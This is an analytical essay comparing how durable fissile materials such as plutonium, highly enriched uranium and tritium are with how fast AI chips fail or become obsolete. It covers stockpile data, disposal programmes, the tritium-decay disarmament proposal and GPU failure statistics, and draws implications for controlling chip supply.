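# How long weapon-usable nuclear material and AI chips stay useful, and what this means for controlling their supply

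## What is being compared: two stocks and the flows that feed them

Supply-side control means limiting who gets an input by controlling its production, sale or export. Governments have applied it since the 1940s to highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials at the core of nuclear weapons. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Much of the writing on AI policy uses nuclear controls as a model for chip controls.

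The two inputs differ in how long they stay useful. Uranium enriched in the 1950s would still work in a weapon today, but hardly anyone would choose to train a leading AI model on chips from 2016. A ban on producing new weapon-grade uranium therefore leaves the existing stock intact, while a ban on delivering new chips seems to leave the holder with a stock that becomes less useful over time. If so, controlling new supply could limit computing power more than it ever limited nuclear material. That depends on what exactly about the chips declines, and how fast.

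### Fissile material

In arms control, fissile material means material that can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms fast enough to blow the material apart. Natural uranium cannot do this because only about 0.7% of it is the isotope uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235. Uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing plants then extract it chemically from the spent fuel, and the product is called separated plutonium.

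The basic idea of a bomb is no secret, and for most would-be builders the material is the harder part, so governments have concentrated on controlling it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states coordinate exports through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, measure quantities before and after each shipment, and warn one another of suspicious activity. Control is easier because the line between civil and military use is fairly clear. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that a country can run ordinary light-water power reactors without ever enriching uranium to bomb grade. France reprocesses spent fuel commercially, so the paper goes too far in calling reprocessing useless for peaceful purposes. But it is right that AI has no such line between civil and military use, since the same model can help a chemist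 with a medicine or a poison.

### AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of initially useless numbers. The chips repeatedly run data through the model, measure the error and adjust the weights. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a leading model needs so many steps that developers spread the work over thousands of chips. The trained weights are stored as a computer file. Running the model for users also requires chips, though each copy needs far fewer than training does.

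The computing power of a stock of chips is the number of calculations it can perform per second. Counting chips is misleading because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. The unit is rough because it ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, but it is good enough to use in rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

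*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to focus on chips rather than on the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also needs. Large clusters are detectable because they fill data centres and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas anyone who has a dataset or a file of weights can copy it. Their computing power is easy to measure, and their supply chain is extremely concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, points to advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, where the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has no rival at comparable scale or yield. It also rates a secret factory for frontier chips as infeasible today and probably for some years.

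*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to states that an international inspectorate had found compliant with its safeguards.

### The stock equation

A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the amount that enters or leaves it each year. One equation connects them:

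$$S_{t+1} = s \times S_t + F_t$$

Here $S_t$ is this year's stock and $S_{t+1}$ next year's. The survival rate $s$ is the share of the stock still in service after one year, and $F_t$ is new supply that the holder makes, buys or smuggles in. The natural unit is the kilogram for nuclear material and the H100-equivalent for chips. If supply is cut off completely, $F_t$ is zero and the holder has a fraction $s^n$ of the original stock left after $n$ years.

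Suppose a holder has 100 units on the day supply ends. The survival rates below are invented, to show how much depends on them.

| | s = 0.99 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after 2 years | 98 | 81 | 49 |
| Left after 5 years | 95 | 59 | 17 |
| Left after 10 years | 90 | 35 | 3 |
| Yearly supply needed to stay at 100 | 1 | 10 | 30 |

The bottom row, $(1-s)$ times the stock, shows where a supplier's leverage comes from. At a survival rate of 0.99, the holder can withstand a cut-off for decades, and the supplier only stops the stock from growing. That can still be worthwhile, since a state with ten bombs' worth of plutonium is less dangerous than one on its way to a thousand. At 0.7, the holder needs 30 new units every year to keep its stock level, so a supplier that missed the chance to refuse last year has another this year.

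The values for HEU and plutonium are closer to 1 than those in any column of the table. So little of either material decays in a year that the stock shrinks substantially only when its owner decides to dilute it, burn it in a reactor or otherwise dispose of it. The right value for chips is much less obvious. Any single constant is a simplification, since a stock of mostly new machines may lose little in its first years and a lot later.

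Proposals for tracking chips already follow this bookkeeping, even where they don't state the equation. Scher and colleagues separate locating existing chips, which requires intelligence agencies and police as well as company records, from tracking new ones as they leave the factory. The chip registry in Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* would record each change of owner and every damaged or retired chip (the losses that $s$ stands for). The article cites registries of fissile material as a precedent.

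### Wearing out, being overtaken, losing value

People who say that chips age quickly may mean any of several things, and only one of them directly lowers $S$.

Chips wear out. When a part fails and nobody repairs it, the chip's physical life ends and its computing power is lost. These failures are the most straightforward losses to include in the survival rate.

Chips also become obsolete when better ones come on the market. An H100 performs as many calculations per second after its successor ships as it did before, but its holder is worse off relative to everyone who can buy the successor. Highly enriched uranium doesn't really become obsolete in this way, since a kilogram from 1960 is as good as a kilogram from last year.

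Chips also lose resale value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a customer has little reason to rent a three-year-old H100 when Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, offers better value, so each new generation pushes down the price of the last. Newer chips also do more work per watt. An operator with a fixed supply of electricity may therefore scrap a working chip because a new one would earn several times as much from the same power. The old chip's economic life then ends, perhaps years before the chip would physically fail.

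The second and third claims differ from the first because they depend on new chips being available. An operator scraps a working H100 because something better can replace it. A holder under a supply cut-off has no better replacement and will presumably keep the H100 running until it breaks. Commercial data centres are therefore likely to retire chips faster than an embargoed country would lose them. A collapse in resale prices is an even weaker guide to that country's losses. It is evidence that better chips exist, and it helps a buyer who cannot get new chips by making old ones cheap.

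### How the literature draws the analogy

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production of AI models with that of enriched uranium. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into yellowcake, and enrichment turns that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model above or below some level of capability. Both chains are long, expensive and open to monitoring, and both end in something with peaceful and harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues also find an advantage for controlling AI, because some steps in making chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

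A footnote qualifies the comparison. Chips carry out the process rather than pass through it, so a chip resembles a centrifuge and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. This matters for lifetimes because the counterpart of highly enriched uranium is then the trained model, and a file of weights does not decay. Centrifuges also break down and are overtaken by better designs, but the uranium they have already enriched stays enriched. Likewise, a holder who finishes training before the cut-off keeps the model and needs only enough chips to run it. Ageing chips can limit what the holder trains next and how many copies run at once. Chips and fissile material remain comparable as things a supplier can withhold, which is the comparison that matters for supply-side control, but the parallel is looser than the phrase "chips are the new uranium" suggests.

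Sastry and colleagues list limitations of their comparison between chips and nuclear material. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they detect uranium. Nuclear control grew out of decades of crises and hard bargaining. Most importantly, nuclear technology has no equivalent to the public release of a model's weights, which lets people with moderate skills skip the expensive training. Sastry and colleagues do not list how long each input lasts as either an advantage or a limitation.

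Two other obvious sources don't list durability as a difference either. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sets out similarities and differences that include dual-use equipment, the need for accounting, the lack of any equivalent to the telltale particles that enrichment releases, and the greater concentration of the chip supply chain. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, several of which liken control of chips to control of fissile material. The differences she collects include AI's intangible software, the dominance of private firms, the difficulty of verification and the lack of agreement about the risks. One of the 43 works may still mention durability, since a summary can omit individual remarks. The closest item is the speed of AI progress, but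 the worry in the literature is that institutions cannot keep up, not that existing hardware gets old.

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to this subject, but they treat obsolete chips as a risk to supply controls. They want governments to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", and they would have inspectors verify the decommissioning of any chip that its owner declares inoperable or obsolete, so that nobody quietly resells it. This precaution would hardly be necessary if obsolescence alone were enough to control supply.

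Other writers reject the comparison outright. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, holds that AI has "no equivalent excludable input". The commentary concedes that a handful of firms dominate chip production but calls their position temporary. Smugglers already get advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for top hardware. These are fair warnings, but "no equivalent" is too strong. Even with smuggling and domestic production, $F$ is smaller than before, though still above zero, so control is partial. Nuclear control is partial too, since North Korea built its weapons partly through illicit procurement networks.

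Another argument in the same commentary bears more directly on ageing. It holds that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is close to binary, because even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises and falls with its performance. The commentary gives this as a reason to drop the nuclear framework, but it could equally be encouraging for supply-side control. An old bomb still deters an enemy who has newer ones, but a model trained on an old and shrinking stock of chips may count for little against a rival's latest model. A cut-off that only holds a country back therefore has a strategic effect with chips that it would not have with bombs.

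But that depends on the use. Progress in hardware and software also lowers the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability, and Sastry and colleagues expect this to weaken many controls on computing power over time. They think such controls may delay a given actor from gaining a capability but not prevent it.

### Easier in what sense, against whom, and for how long

A claim that something is "easier to control" can be tested only against a specific goal. If a government cuts off supply to leave the other side with less computing power than it has today, only chips that leave service count. If it wants the other side to fall behind, obsolescence helps, because the rest of the world keeps buying better chips. But obsolescence doesn't help if the goal is to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Old chips can still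 do the same calculations, and better algorithms get more out of them each year.

The target matters as much. A country with no chip industry comes near the textbook case of $F = 0$, but China does not, because it makes chips. A small group may need so few chips that the survival rate of a national stock is irrelevant. *How to Catch a GPU* mentions, as a worst-case option, a treaty that stops production for everyone. With no new chips anywhere, better ones would not overtake existing chips, so only wear would make existing stocks less useful.

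A cut-off takes time to shrink the stock. Even with a survival rate of 0.7, the holder still has most of it after one year. The stock dwindles over enough years, but in that time the holder can build factories, find smugglers and learn to do more with less. According to AI Frontiers, export controls provide a window of time before competitors catch up. The ageing of chips gives suppliers of computing power an advantage that uranium suppliers never had only if the stock shrinks enough to matter before that window closes.

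## How long plutonium and highly enriched uranium last, and what that did to nuclear control

Left alone, a nuclear stock shrinks only through radioactive decay. Every unstable isotope has a half-life, the time in which half of its atoms turn into atoms of something else. For a half-life of $T$ years, the share left after $t$ years is

$$2^{-t/T}$$

Plutonium-239 makes up more than 90% of the plutonium that weapon designers prefer. *Properties of Plutonium Isotopes*, a table from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, lists its half-life as 24,110 years. So about 99.86% ($2^{-50/24110}$) of the plutonium-239 that a reactor made in 1976 still exists in 2026, and a warhead core with four kilograms of it has lost less than six grams over those 50 years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 704 million years, so twenty-five tonnes of highly enriched uranium, roughly what France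 keeps for weapons, lose about one gram in the same time.

| Isotope | Half-life | Survival rate per year | Left after 10 years | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 704 million years | 0.999999999 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,110 years | 0.99997 | 99.97% | 99.86% |
| Plutonium-241 | 14.4 years | 0.953 | 62% | 9% |
| Tritium | 12.3 years | 0.945 | 57% | 6% |

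Plutonium-241 is a minor ingredient of weapon plutonium. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that makes warheads more powerful, and its rapid decay once inspired a disarmament plan.

### Americium and the ageing of warhead cores

Reactors that make plutonium-239 also make a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Americium splits less readily when neutrons hit it, and it gives off gamma rays that make old plutonium more hazardous to handle than fresh. The effect in weapons is small because plutonium-241 makes up only about 0.5% of the core alloy, according to Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) in *Pit Lifetime*. They calculate that cores would last from several hundred to over a thousand years if changes in composition were the only kind of ageing. Plutonium from power reactors contains much more plutonium-241, so its owners may have to remove the americium chemically before turning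 an old stock into fuel.

The metal also ages. A warhead core, or pit, is a shell of plutonium alloy. Conventional explosives crush it until a chain reaction starts, and this first explosion sets off the weapon's larger second stage. When a plutonium nucleus decays, it shoots out a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking other atoms out of place, and the helium gathers in tiny bubbles. Engineers worried that pits would swell, as some reactor metals do, or that old plutonium would compress differently during detonation. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its laboratories can't check by exploding an old one.

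Scientists at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories studied the question indirectly. They reanalyzed data from underground tests of pits of various ages, measured old plutonium and simulated explosions with aged metal. To study the effects of longer aging, they added plutonium-238, which damages the metal much faster because its half-life is only 88 years. For each type of warhead, they compared the margin $M$, by which the first explosion exceeds what the second stage needs, with the uncertainty $U$ in their figures. They considered a pit's life over when $U$ equaled $M$.

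Hemley and colleagues reviewed this work for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. They concluded that most types had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the rest. They found no evidence of swelling, and noted that much of the damage to plutonium repairs itself as displaced atoms settle back into place.

Later assessments varied more. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* cites a 2008 memo by the US energy and defense secretaries that put the minimum pit lifetime at 85 to 100 years, and a 2012 Livermore study that found no unexpected ageing problems for at least 150 years. In a November 2019 letter, JASON criticized the laboratories for giving the subject too little priority and warned that their computer codes might not be valid for very old pits. It saw no impending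 problem but urged the government to resume making new pits. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US warheads, accepted the findings when it sent the letter to the Senate (NNSA 2020).

The latest review, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), reports that some effects of age began to show in experiments after 2010, but that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and the changes do not call present performance into question. Only the summary is public. According to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026), NNSA withheld the full report, whose conclusions may weaken the agency's case for large-scale pit production. NNSA's placeholder cost for one of the two planned pit factories is $25 billion.

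This disagreement matters more for the US budget than for nuclear control. It concerns how much margin particular designs will have at 80 or 100 years old, and a shrinking margin is a problem for a country that cannot make many pits. The United States made only 31 between 2007 and 2011 for one warhead programme. But a country with a pit factory can melt old pits, take out the americium and cast new ones, so it can keep using the plutonium even though the weapon may wear out in decades. Other parts of a warhead need replacing anyway, and NNSA lists ageing high explosives among the reasons for refurbishment.

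### Who holds the material

At the start of 2025, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium but only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. Most of the other 430 tonnes of plutonium either came from power-reactor fuel or is weapon material that governments have promised not to use again.

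Such a promise is a legal barrier and not a physical one. In the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, point out that even typical power-reactor plutonium is usable in a first-generation weapon. They give these estimates of what each nuclear-armed state has in weapons or available for them:

| State | HEU, tonnes | Plutonium, tonnes | Production of HEU / military plutonium |
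|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 ± 120 | 88 ± 8 | stopped 1988 for weapons / stopped 2010 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | stopped 1992 / stopped 1988 |
| France | 25 ± 6 | 6 ± 1 | stopped 1996 / stopped 1992 |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 | stopped 1962 / stopped 1995 |
| China | 14 ± 3 | 2.9 ± 0.6 | stopped 1987 / stopped 1991 |
| Pakistan | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 0.62 ± 0.21 | continuing / continuing |
| India | none listed | 0.73 ± 0.17 | continuing for submarine fuel / continuing |
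| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 ± 0.1 | unknown / continuing |
| North Korea | uncertain | 0.04 | uncertain / continuing |

The five states with the largest stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium stopped producing these materials between 1962 and 2010, but they still hold nearly all of them. Russia and the United States alone hold more than 90% of the highly enriched uranium and about 90% of the plutonium.

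### France builds new warheads from old material

On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. France would also stop publishing figures on its arsenal (Flatoff, 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). France has no plant that makes military plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It shut its enrichment complex at Pierrelatte in 1996 and is dismantling it, according to *Countries*, IPFM's set of national profiles.

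France doesn't need either kind of plant for its new warheads. Its armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told a newspaper that France had kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads dismantled after the Cold War, and that this was enough for the new ones. The estimates in IPFM's *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials* (2026) support her claim. France's 300 warheads contain perhaps 1.2 tonnes of plutonium and 5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, or about 4 kilograms of plutonium and 17 kilograms of uranium per warhead. France has about five times those total amounts, enough for some 1,500 similar warheads.

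The uranium figure is disputed, however. Kristensen and Korda note a 2014 analysis that suggests Pierrelatte ran for a shorter time and at a lower capacity than experts had assumed. In that case France would have between 6 and 10 tonnes, give or take 2, which is enough for roughly 360 to 600 warheads. The Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* also concludes that the 1996 halt limits any large expansion. Old material therefore clearly covers a modest increase and may cover a return to the Cold War level of about 600 warheads, but it would not support an arsenal of several thousand.

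China may have less plutonium to spare. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, some 20 more than a year before. At the French figure of four kilograms each, those would take about 2.5 of its 2.9 tonnes of plutonium. This is a rough guide, since Chinese designs may use more or less. On the same assumption, Russia's 88 tonnes would be enough for 22,000 warheads. A halt in production, however long, therefore does little to limit a country with a large surplus, and mainly constrains those that want a bigger arsenal and have little material to spare.

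China could also get new plutonium from two reprocessing plants near Jinta, in Gansu province, which appear to be complete, although their status is uncertain. Each could process 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of such fuel is plutonium, so one plant at full capacity would separate about two tonnes of plutonium a year, though Kristensen and Korda caution that real output is often a small fraction of design capacity.

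### Whether a cut-off treaty should cover existing stocks

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. The natural forum was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member has a veto. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian diplomat who consulted the members, found them split over whether the treaty should also cover existing material. The mandate he secured in 1995 left the question open and let delegations raise it once talks began. A committee met briefly in 1998. The members agreed on a programme of work in 2009, but Pakistan then blocked it and has opposed negotiations under the 1995 mandate ever since.

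The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India want a ban on future production only. Such a ban would stop stocks of weapon material from growing anywhere, and inspectors could concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing plants without going near warheads. If the treaty also covered past production, governments would have to declare, and perhaps give up, their most secret holdings. That would make it a disarmament treaty, which the states with the most material would be unlikely to sign.

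Pakistan objects that a ban on future production would freeze existing imbalances, particularly with India. The two countries have about the same amount of weapon plutonium, and Pakistan also has some five tonnes of weapon uranium. But India has about 11 tonnes of power-reactor plutonium outside international safeguards. Kristensen and Korda list it as not directly available for weapons because India intends it as reactor fuel. A treaty limited to new production could leave India free to use this plutonium in weapons instead. Pakistan's objection therefore has substance, though Pakistan also benefits from the delay in agreeing a treaty, because it continues to produce plutonium and uranium for weapons in the meantime.

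Some proposals would leave weapon stocks alone but forbid governments from moving civilian plutonium, or material they have declared surplus, into weapons. IPFM published a draft treaty of this kind in 2009. It could cover India's 11 tonnes if India declared them civilian.

This dispute exists because the material lasts. If plutonium decayed as fast as tritium, and France had six tonnes when it stopped production in 1992, France would now have less than one tonne, too little even for the 300 warheads it already had. A production ban would then have led to gradual disarmament, and negotiators could have left existing stocks to decay. Because plutonium decays far more slowly, a ban on new production lets governments put off the question of old stocks indefinitely.

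### Disposing of uranium and plutonium

If material doesn't decay, someone has to dispose of it. This is fairly simple for highly enriched uranium, because mixing it with less enriched uranium lowers the share of uranium-235. Blending one kilogram at 90% with 28 kilograms at 1.5% makes 29 kilograms at about 4.5%, a normal level for reactor fuel. A country would have to enrich the mixture again to get bomb material back.

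Under a 1993 agreement with the United States, later nicknamed Megatons to Megawatts, Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapon programme by 2013, and US power stations bought the resulting fuel. At the programme's height, this fuel supplied about a tenth of US electricity. The programme worked partly because it earned Russia roughly $17 billion. But it took two decades, and Russia still has the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium.

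Simple dilution does not work for plutonium, because nearly every mixture of its isotopes is usable in weapons and a chemist can separate it from uranium or most other materials a government might mix with it. The main ways to dispose of it are to burn it in reactors as mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, or to lock it into a ceramic or other waste form and bury it. Both are expensive. Mixed-oxide fuel usually costs more than ordinary uranium fuel, so a government has to pay somebody to use it.

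Under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000, as amended in 2010, the United States and Russia were each to eliminate 34 tonnes of weapon plutonium, according to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). The combined 68 tonnes would have been enough for up to 17,000 warheads. To eliminate its share, the United States began building a mixed-oxide fuel factory at Savannah River in South Carolina. The estimated cost rose to many times the original figure, and the United States abandoned the project in 2018 after spending billions. NNSA is now converting the unfinished building into a factory for pits, the plutonium cores of warheads.

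In place of the factory, the Energy Department planned to dilute the plutonium with other material and bury it in New Mexico, at a cost of roughly $20 billion. Russia objected that buried plutonium keeps its weapon-grade mix of isotopes, so the United States could recover it. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing unfriendly American actions. Vindobona's *Russian Duma Seals Withdrawal from Plutonium Agreement with the U.S* names the disposal method as the underlying dispute. On 27 October 2025 President Putin signed the law that ended Russia's participation.

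It is unclear whether Russia is now free to use its 34 tonnes of plutonium in weapons. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), a specialist blog, argues that it is not, because the decree that suspended the agreement in 2016 separately ruled out military use. Kristensen and Korda think the new law may have renounced that pledge for 25 tonnes stored at Mayak in the Urals. Even if the blog is right, the protection is weak, since a president can replace one decree with another. The plutonium would be as suitable for weapons as it was in 2000.

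The United States dropped its own burial plan in May 2025 and set up a programme to offer the plutonium to industry. The Department of Energy (2026) is negotiating over nearly 20 tonnes with five companies that hope to turn it into fuel for new types of reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium*, the offer consists of 4.4 tonnes of metal and 15.3 tonnes of oxide. Some start-ups call this a better use than burial, but nonproliferation experts are uneasy about the plan. The government has never before made weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies, according to *U.S. Seeks to Give Weapons Grade Plutonium to Start Ups for Fuel* (2026). Involving more companies and transport routes would also create more places to guard.

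Britain chose the opposite course. It had accumulated plutonium at Sellafield, in north-west England, for a generation of reactors that it never built. In January 2025 the government gave up on using this plutonium as fuel and decided to immobilise it in a stable solid for eventual burial. It still had to choose the technology, and expected to approve the main construction programme only around the end of the decade, so the material will need guarding for a long time. Britain stores 140.9 tonnes, of which it owns 116.8, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*, a summary of national reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

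Those reports also show how slowly disposal has gone. The United States listed 4.7 tonnes of plutonium as disposed of as waste in 2022 and 5.3 tonnes in 2024. At that rate of 0.3 tonnes a year, disposing of its remaining 49.4 tonnes of surplus would take about 165 years. Meanwhile, the world's declared civilian plutonium grew by about 5 tonnes in 2024, because reprocessing plants separated more than reactors used.

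### Gaps in the records

Any agreement that caps or reduces stocks needs a declared baseline, the amount each state reports at the start. For nuclear material, that means reconstructing production that began in the 1940s. The US and British weapon figures are based on official data. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* warns that most other figures are non-governmental estimates, often with large uncertainties.

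Estimates of Russia's highly enriched uranium are uncertain by 120 tonnes in either direction, several times what France is likely to have in total. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, about what a first bomb might take. At 90% enrichment, 120 tonnes contain more than 4,000 such quantities. Estimates for North Korea range from 330 to 1,860 kilograms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has enough for a dozen bombs or several dozen.

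Openness reduces uncertainty about plutonium stocks but doesn't remove it. When the US government published its plutonium accounts for 1944 to 2009, its records showed 2.4 tonnes more than its physical inventories, about 2% of the roughly 112 tonnes it had made or acquired. Officials attribute such differences to poor early measurements, material stuck in pipes and equipment, and underestimates of how much was discarded as waste. This is plausible, and nobody has shown that any large amount was stolen. Even so, at four kilograms each, 2.4 tonnes would be enough for 600 warheads, twice the French arsenal. Another country would have to take the US explanation largely on trust, since a dishonest government could give the same one.

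Physical evidence can narrow the range. In reactors with graphite cores, neutrons change trace elements in the graphite, so a sample can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor made over its life. This method, called nuclear archaeology, requires access to the site and can't find a hidden container. It also can't help once the evidence has been destroyed, which is one reason to take samples before old plants are demolished.

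Durability makes these gaps permanent, whereas an omission from a register of chips would become less serious each year if chips aged quickly enough.

Iran's uranium is a recent example of such a gap. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June and again in early 2026. Kristensen and Korda describe the state of the enrichment plants as uncertain and list the uranium as unsafeguarded as of March 2026. The attacks may have stopped production for years, but any uranium that survived will remain usable for as long as someone keeps it.

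### The tritium proposal

Tritium is not a fissile material, but modern warheads depend on it. Designers put a few grams of it into the pit as a gas, mixed with deuterium, another form of hydrogen. When the plutonium starts to explode, the gases fuse and release a burst of neutrons, which split much more plutonium before the core flies apart. This process, called boosting, allows a small, light first stage to set off the second.

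A stock of tritium loses about 5.5% a year, so its owner must keep making more. France shut its last two tritium reactors in December 2009. Without new supply, it would have had about 40% of its 2009 stock left by the time of Macron's announcement. In 2024 the government said it planned to make tritium in a civilian power reactor at Civaux. In the same interview, Vautrin said tritium was the one material for the new warheads that France could not recover from old ones.

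The United States faced this problem in 1988, when safety concerns shut down the Savannah River reactors that made its tritium. Some arms controllers saw an opportunity for the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop making tritium and reduce their arsenals at the rate it decayed, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes. Each side would move tritium from retired warheads into those it kept. If every warhead needed a fixed amount and neither side had reserves, an arsenal of 20,000 warheads would fall to 10,000 after 12 years and to 5,000 after 25.

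Supporters argued that a production limit would force deep cuts and save billions of dollars on new plants, The Washington Post reported in February 1989. It would also have given both governments a timetable. Most arms agreements require a new negotiation for each further cut, but under this one a government that did nothing would gradually have lost boosted warheads.

Opponents feared that a shortage of tritium would undermine the American deterrent, and decay would continue whatever other countries did. The side with the larger secret reserve would also have felt the shortage later. Compliance would have been hard to check because the quantities were so small and some civilian reactors produce tritium as a by-product. *International Control of Tritium to Prevent Horizontal Proliferation* (Kalinowski and Colschen, 1994) later proposed monitoring all civilian facilities that make or use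 tritium, which gives an idea of how extensive inspections would have needed to be.

The plan could have reduced the number of modern warheads and the threat they posed, but it would not have disarmed anyone completely. A boosted warhead loses power as its tritium decays, and its second stage may eventually fail. The plutonium and uranium remain, however, and a government could rebuild them into heavier, unboosted weapons like those of the early 1950s.

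Neither superpower adopted the joint halt. The United States wanted new production reactors and the Soviet Union still had working ones, so the Soviet Union would have given up a capability that the United States had temporarily lost. After the Cold War ended, both governments made large cuts to their arsenals for political reasons, and the American debate lost its urgency for both sides. Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991), at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, projected US tritium needs for an arsenal of 11,975 warheads from 2000 onward. The actual arsenal in 2000 was about 10,600 warheads, and tritium from retired warheads supplied those that remained.

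The United States made almost no tritium between 1988 and 2003. Over those fifteen years its arsenal fell 57%, from about 23,200 warheads to about 10,000, and decay would remove the same share of a tritium stock. Decay did not drive the cuts, even though the totals match what the proposal would have produced under a treaty. The arsenal had already halved by 1993, when only a quarter of the tritium had decayed. A shortage can force reductions only on a holder that cannot restart supply or has agreed not to. The United States faced neither limit, and in 2003 it began making tritium again in a civilian power reactor in Tennessee.

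## How AI chips wear out and lose value

Tritium decays at the same rate in every warhead, so anyone who knows the size of a stock can calculate how much will remain in ten years. AI chips don't fail at a fixed rate, because how long a chip lasts depends on how hot it runs and how heavily its owner uses it. A chip fails when its memory develops too many faults or a small part on its circuit board corrodes.

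### Interruptions in Meta's training run

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B, then its largest language model, on 16,384 H100s. During one 54-day stretch the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these stops to faulty GPUs, including the NVLink connections between them, and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for Tom's Hardware, turns these figures into a yearly rate:

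$$\frac{148+72}{16{,}384}\times\frac{365}{54}\approx 9\%$$

He adds that the total over three years would be about 27%. If each of those stops had meant a dead chip, 91% of chips would survive each year.

But the 9% is an interruption rate, and the number of chips that Meta threw away could be far smaller. All the chips in such a run work on the same model and exchange results after every step, so a fault in one halts the rest. Engineers then find the fault and restart from the last saved copy. Sometimes a reset is enough to get the chip working again. A chip with a recurring fault can also stop the run twice and be counted twice.

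Meta's figure isn't quite an upper limit either, because its H100s were fairly new and 54 days is too short to reveal faults that appear after several years of heat. Operators' replacement records are better evidence of those faults and of how many chips leave service.

### Chips that operators replaced

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) counted errors and replacements on Delta, a research cluster that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) runs in Illinois.

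| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replaced per year | 0.4% | 0.8% |

GPU errors are far more common than replacements. Most of the errors on Delta's A100s involved the unit that manages memory access, which can also raise an error when a user's program has a bug. Another 3,857 errors, or about 3.5 per chip per year, came from a small helper processor on the GPU. These were real failures, and they usually stopped the GPU until someone reset it or rebooted the machine. The method that gives Meta's chips a failure rate of 9% would give Delta's A100s a rate of 350% from these errors alone. Yet the operators replaced only four A100s in two and a half years, all because they would no longer start.

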